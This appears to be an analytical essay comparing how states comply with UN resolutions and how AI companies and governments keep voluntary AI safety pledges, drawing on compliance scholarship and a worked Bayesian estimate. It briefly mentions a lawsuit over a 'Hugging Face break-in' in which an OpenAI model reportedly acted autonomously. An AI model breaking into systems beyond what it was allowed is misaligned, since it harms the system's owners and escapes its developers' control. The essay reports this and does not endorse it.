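| Israel and Hamas: Gaza plan | In outline | Not on the order of steps | Board of Peace | The United States, up to a point | Stalled |
| Indonesia: leave East Timor | No | Yes | Anyone could see | The United States and lenders, but only in 1999 | Left after 24 years |
| Morocco: hold a referendum | Yes | Not on who could vote | UN mission | The United States and France could but would not | Never held |
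| United States: stop arming the Contras | No | Yes | Anyone could see | Nobody in the Council, because of the veto | Refused |
| Russia: obey North Korea sanctions | Yes | Yes | UN panel, until Russia's veto | Western states, with little effect | Partly kept, then broken |
| Britain: leave Chagos | No | Yes | Anyone could see | Courts and tribunals, to a degree | Treaty signed but not in force |
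| United States: end Cuba embargo | No | Yes | UN reports | Trading partners, on one part of it | Mostly ignored |
| Companies: 2023 White House pledge | Yes | Mostly not | Nobody official | Nobody did | Public evidence for about half |
| Companies: publish a framework (Seoul) | Yes | Yes | Anyone could see | Critics, through bad publicity | Ten of 16 on time |
| Companies: stop unsafe models (Seoul) | Yes | Companies set the limits | Rarely possible | Nobody did | Four leaders loosened their policies |
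| Governments: agree on risk thresholds (Seoul) | Yes | Fairly | Anyone could see | Nobody did | None agreed |
| Companies: 2026 White House accord | Yes | On dates | Auditors chosen by the companies | The US government could but seems unwilling | Too early to tell |
| United States and China: AI incident channel | Yes | No | Nobody | Each could stop sharing its own warnings | Unclear |

In almost all the UN cases, anyone could see what the addressee was doing, so poor monitoring can't explain why the cases turned out so differently. Vagueness explains a little more, since it helped to stall the Gaza plan and the Western Sahara referendum, but most of the demands that governments ignored were clear.

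Morocco, Russia and the parties in Gaza all fell short of what they had accepted. Agreeing to a commitment evidently isn't enough to make parties keep it once circumstances change or they reach the painful part.

The UN results best fit the explanation that states comply when refusing would have serious consequences for them. Iraq and Indonesia gave way when states with the means to hurt them decided to do so, and Britain changed its position after a series of legal defeats. This pattern is partly hindsight, though, because it is easy to call a state "willing" once it has acted. In August 1999, few observers would have listed the United States as willing to punish Indonesia.

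The AI cases can't show what penalties would achieve, because nobody has formally penalised a company or government for breaking one of these pledges. The cases differ mainly in how exact the pledges were and how hard they were to keep. Companies were fairly good at publishing a document by a fixed date, but much worse at keeping a promise that might mean giving up their next model.

That difference points to a factor the four questions leave out, which is how much the addressee would lose by complying. Scholars of international law and politics have argued for decades about how far this factor explains why states keep their word.

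### Failure without defiance

Chayes and Chayes (1993), two American lawyers who had both served in government, give the most optimistic account. *On Compliance* argued that states rarely break treaties on purpose. It traced most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, a government's lack of capacity, and the time that social and economic changes take. A government that promises to cut sulphur emissions, for example, has to change what power stations and drivers do. It can pass the right law and still miss the target because it lacks inspectors or money.

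They also gave reasons to expect compliance. States negotiate for terms they can live with, and need not join a treaty that harms their interests. Once a state has joined, following the rules saves its officials from weighing the pros and cons each time. Anyone in the government who wants to break a rule also has to persuade colleagues who regard it as law.

Chayes and Chayes thought nobody could measure the general level of compliance. They asked how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Lists of ignored resolutions have the same problem, because they leave out the invasions that didn't happen.

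Their account fits several of the cases. The ambiguous wording of Resolution 242 let Israel and the Arab states each claim to be right. In California, OpenAI and the Midas Project read the same sentence of OpenAI's framework in opposite ways. Lack of capacity may also help explain why governments missed their target for shared risk thresholds, since researchers still disagree about how to measure the risks.

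One of Chayes and Chayes's Cold War examples closely resembles AI developers' testing of their own models. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test components of a space-based missile defence, which a treaty with the Soviet Union prohibited. The Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked each test against detailed internal rules and approved those it judged too limited to fall under the ban. Chayes and Chayes say the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A developer that sets its own danger threshold, tests its own model and announces that the model falls below the threshold is asking for similar trust, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether it is being honest.

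The account fits other cases badly. Israel understood the demand to stop building settlements and had the capacity to stop. Russia knew what it had voted for. Abram Chayes knew of such exceptions because he had been one of Nicaragua's lawyers in its case against the United States. The three causes also do not explain every failure to meet an agreed target. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe had clear wording and gave its members enough time, and members with more political capacity did not comply better.

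Still, ignored resolutions are weaker evidence against this theory than they seem, because the theory concerns agreements that states negotiated for themselves. Chayes and Chayes wrote that if non-compliance is endemic, the original bargain probably didn't reflect the interests of those living under it. The UN struck no bargain with Indonesia or Israel when it passed resolutions telling them to give up something they were determined to keep. Russia's conduct is a more serious problem for the theory, because Russia helped make the rules it broke.

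### Easy promises

High compliance can also mean that states promise very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrated this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

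Treaties pose the same problem because governments choose what to promise. Downs and his colleagues therefore wanted to know a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. If most treaties are shallow, a good compliance record is weak evidence that states would keep a demanding promise without a penalty for breaking it.

They used a simple model to show why depth matters. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Both gain from the deal, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating while the other kept its word. The deeper the agreed cut, the more tempting it is to cheat. The only deterrent is that the other country will retaliate by raising its own tariffs for a while. With the numbers they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent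 retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but it is plausible that deeper promises generally need larger penalties.

From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at least several times over the legal limit. The rules then required separate ballast tanks, which were expensive but easy to inspect, and compliance became almost perfect. Ports could turn away or detain a tanker without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000.

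Downs and colleagues credit the penalty for much of this, while supporters of the more optimistic view emphasise that the new rule was easier to monitor. The penalty and the ease of monitoring changed at the same time, so the example can't show how much each contributed. For AI, it suggests looking for requirements that an outsider can verify and that someone can enforce when a model is released. California's rule that a developer must publish its report by the day it releases a model is a modest example.

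The theory fits the AI cases well. The New Delhi Declaration required almost nothing of governments, so they could hardly break it. Anthropic's promise to pause was much more demanding, and the company dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

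Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as reinforcing what had worked, improving the rest and adding transparency. That may well be sincere, but the company removed the core of its promise when keeping it looked likely to be burdensome, as one would expect of a promise that carries no penalty for breaking it.

Other cases fit less well. OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August 2026 although no outsider could fine it for continuing, and North Sea governments made real cuts under a text that no court could enforce. Downs and his colleagues partly account for these cases by accepting that changes in technology, prices, ideas or domestic politics can make deeper cooperation possible without much enforcement. Public alarm about the North Sea may have been such a change, and Indonesia's economic collapse certainly was.

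Depth is hard to measure for the same reason that effect is. Downs and his colleagues considered the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer fairly shallow because most of the cuts they examined came before states ratified it. Given what the protocol later achieved, that judgement now looks too harsh, since modest initial commitments can lead to much more demanding ones.

### Why anyone signs a weak text

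A signatory might have good reasons to prefer a non-binding text, even if it intends to comply. Kenneth Abbott, a legal scholar, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, set out several in 2000. They compared international agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are and how much authority they give outsiders to interpret and apply them. They called an agreement "soft law" if it was weak in at least one of these respects, even if it was strong in the others.

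In their view, soft law is quicker to negotiate and takes less control away from governments. It suits subjects that nobody understands well yet, because the parties can learn before committing. It also makes compromise easier. All of this applies to AI, where a strict threshold written in 2023 might have measured the wrong ability by 2026.

Their theory fits the history of safety frameworks quite well. The voluntary versions came first, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that they became a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and for the Californian and European laws. But soft law can also be a way to avoid binding law. The theory fits the summits less well, because governments made vaguer declarations between Bletchley and New Delhi even as they learned more about the risks.

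Andrew Guzman, another legal scholar, was puzzled that states often leave monitoring and dispute settlement out of their agreements, since a state that means to keep its word should want others to be able to check and believe it. His explanation is roughly that sanctions are wasteful because they hurt the violator without fully compensating anyone else, so states that expect a few violations may be better off with a weaker agreement. The same reasoning could apply to an honest AI company worried about lawsuits over small mistakes. But it doesn't explain why the 2026 accord lets companies keep their auditors' findings private, since publishing a summary would destroy nothing of value except perhaps some trade secrets. A simpler explanation is that some companies expect the findings to embarrass them.

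### Do promises change signers or only select them?

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested whether a promise changes behaviour or just attracts states that were going to comply anyway. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports.

An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons found that states bound by Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for differences such as economic conditions. But the IMF usually encouraged states to sign only once they had removed most of their restrictions. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. Comparing signers with non-signers therefore doesn't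 separate the effect of signing from the changes states had already made.

Von Stein used a statistical model that tried to correct for causes of signing that researchers can't observe, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a government that intends to comply is more likely to sign, but that signing may also make it try harder when compliance becomes difficult, because breaking its word would damage its reputation. They added that some states may have removed restrictions because they were about to sign. If so, the treaty caused part of the early improvement that von Stein counted against it.

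They also challenged her statistics. They put her estimate of the treaty's effect at 13 percentage points, compared with the original 27, but found that selection accounted for only a small part of the gap. Most of it came from how the two studies handled the time since a state's last restriction. When they matched similar signers and non-signers, the effect was close to the original figure. This makes it hard to believe that the promise had no effect, but an estimate that a technical choice can halve is not very solid.

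The timing of AI companies' frameworks suggests that the Seoul pledge, too, both attracted three companies that already complied and probably prompted the late rush to publish before the Paris deadline.

Six of the 16 original Seoul signatories missed the deadline, which is hard to explain if only willing companies signed. Simmons and Hopkins argue that treaties select serious governments partly because ratification takes political effort. A voluntary pledge may not select companies in the same way, because a chief executive can agree to one in an afternoon. Signing one is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions than ratifying a treaty, and the signatory has less to lose by ignoring it.

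The filter works differently for UN resolutions, because only states with a veto, or with an ally that has one, can choose which demands apply to them. Comparing the failure rates of resolutions and AI declarations directly would therefore be a mistake, even if researchers knew both.

### What supports the inference

The best argument for expecting AI pledges to fail like UN resolutions is that, in both fields, those who could punish violations are often the ones asked to comply, or their allies. The United States and China are permanent members of the Security Council and the leading AI powers, so no higher authority can make either keep an AI declaration. American AI companies depend on a government that wants them to beat their Chinese competitors.

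Promises in both fields have also weakened as keeping them required greater sacrifices. Examples are Russia's promises on North Korea and leading developers' promises to stop unsafe models. Governments and companies have found it easier to change a promise's wording, or how compliance is checked, than to admit breaking it.

It is less convincing to argue that, since even binding orders fail, non-binding promises must fail more often. Legal force made so little difference to what the Security Council's permanent members did that its absence can't be a major reason to expect AI pledges to fail. AI pledges, like the ignored resolutions, lack a willing enforcer.

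### What counts against it

To comply with a resolution, a government usually has to give up land, weapons or a military campaign that it considers vital, whereas a company can keep most AI pledges by publishing something, hiring someone or running a test. A leader who abandons a national cause may lose power, but a company can hire an auditor without its customers noticing.

Companies also answer to people who have no equivalent in the Security Council:

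- **Courts.** Duball describes a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its model acted autonomously. No private citizen could have taken Russia to court over the North Korean missiles and expected it to pay.
- **Investors.** Shareholders who fear the legal claims that Anthropic has warned them about have a reason to ask whether the company keeps its safety promises.
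- **Staff.** OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed internal security warnings, but company emails about them still reached the New York Times.
- **Legislatures.** The European Union and California made parts of the Seoul pledge compulsory without waiting for Washington. A protector's veto can block the whole Security Council, but the White House has no veto over Brussels.

Lawsuits, state laws and customers are all unreliable ways to make AI companies keep their promises. Lawsuits take years, and Congress has already tried to override state AI laws. Customers can make things worse, because many want the most capable model now and will leave a company that keeps its promise by delaying a release for safety. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

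The comparison with the Council is therefore closer for governments' declarations than for companies' pledges. The United States can ignore an AI declaration much as it ignored the judgment on Nicaragua, but OpenAI can't ignore a European regulator unless it is prepared to leave the European market or a friendly government persuades the regulator to back down.

A sceptic can reply that companies keep the promises they choose because those promises are so easy to keep. This is largely right for the documents and meetings that make up much of the AI record. But this comparison is meant to test a different claim, that companies will break AI pledges much as UN resolutions have been ignored. High compliance would be evidence against that claim, but it would be consistent with the sceptic's view that companies keep their pledges while behaving much as they would have anyway.

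The sceptic's reply can also become impossible to disprove, if the sceptic takes any broken promise as evidence that pledges are worthless and any kept promise as evidence that it was easy to keep. To avoid this, observers should judge how hard a promise is to keep before they know whether the company kept it. Even then, vague wording of the kind Stelling and colleagues found in companies' frameworks makes the difficulty hard to judge.

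### How much the UN record should move an estimate

To illustrate with a made-up figure, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI pledges will mostly fail. They then learn that states have ignored many Security Council resolutions. How much this should change their estimate depends on how much more likely that record would be if AI pledges fail than if they hold.

It would be likely in both. The veto and the Council's choice of cases would have produced plenty of ignored resolutions however AI companies were going to behave. Say the probability of seeing such a record is 0.9 if AI pledges fail and 0.7 if they hold. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of failure is

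$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.45}{0.80} \approx 0.56$$

So a 50% expectation of failure rises only to about 56%. Direct evidence that was three times as likely if AI pledges fail as if they hold would instead raise it from 50% to 75%. Developers have loosened their promises to stop, which might be evidence of roughly that strength, at least about promises that require large sacrifices. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they would raise the expectation from 50% to about 79%.

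The UN record should count for more when the question is whether governments will keep their own AI declarations, because the same states are involved and nobody can compel them. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.45, for example, the expectation of failure would rise from 50% to 67%. The record should count for less when the promise is only to publish a document. Direct evidence can also point the other way. The rush to publish before the Paris deadline suggests that simple promises with a date are more likely to be kept.

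Counting the same evidence repeatedly would distort the result much more. Someone who treated ten resolutions on the same dispute as independent evidence, each with the probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, would go from 50% to over 92%. But one refusal and one protector usually explain all ten, so together they deserve little more weight than a single resolution. Likewise, developers that loosened their promises because they were watching each other did not fail independently.

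Missing the accord's December deadlines would be stronger evidence about whether companies keep such pledges than meeting them would. Stan reports that the White House published the dates itself, so a company that misses one can't easily deny having agreed to it. Suppose a company would meet the deadlines with probability 0.95 if such pledges generally hold and 0.8 if they generally fail, since hiring an auditor is easy. If we start with a 50% probability that such pledges generally fail, meeting the deadlines would lower it only to about 46%, while missing them would raise it to 80%.
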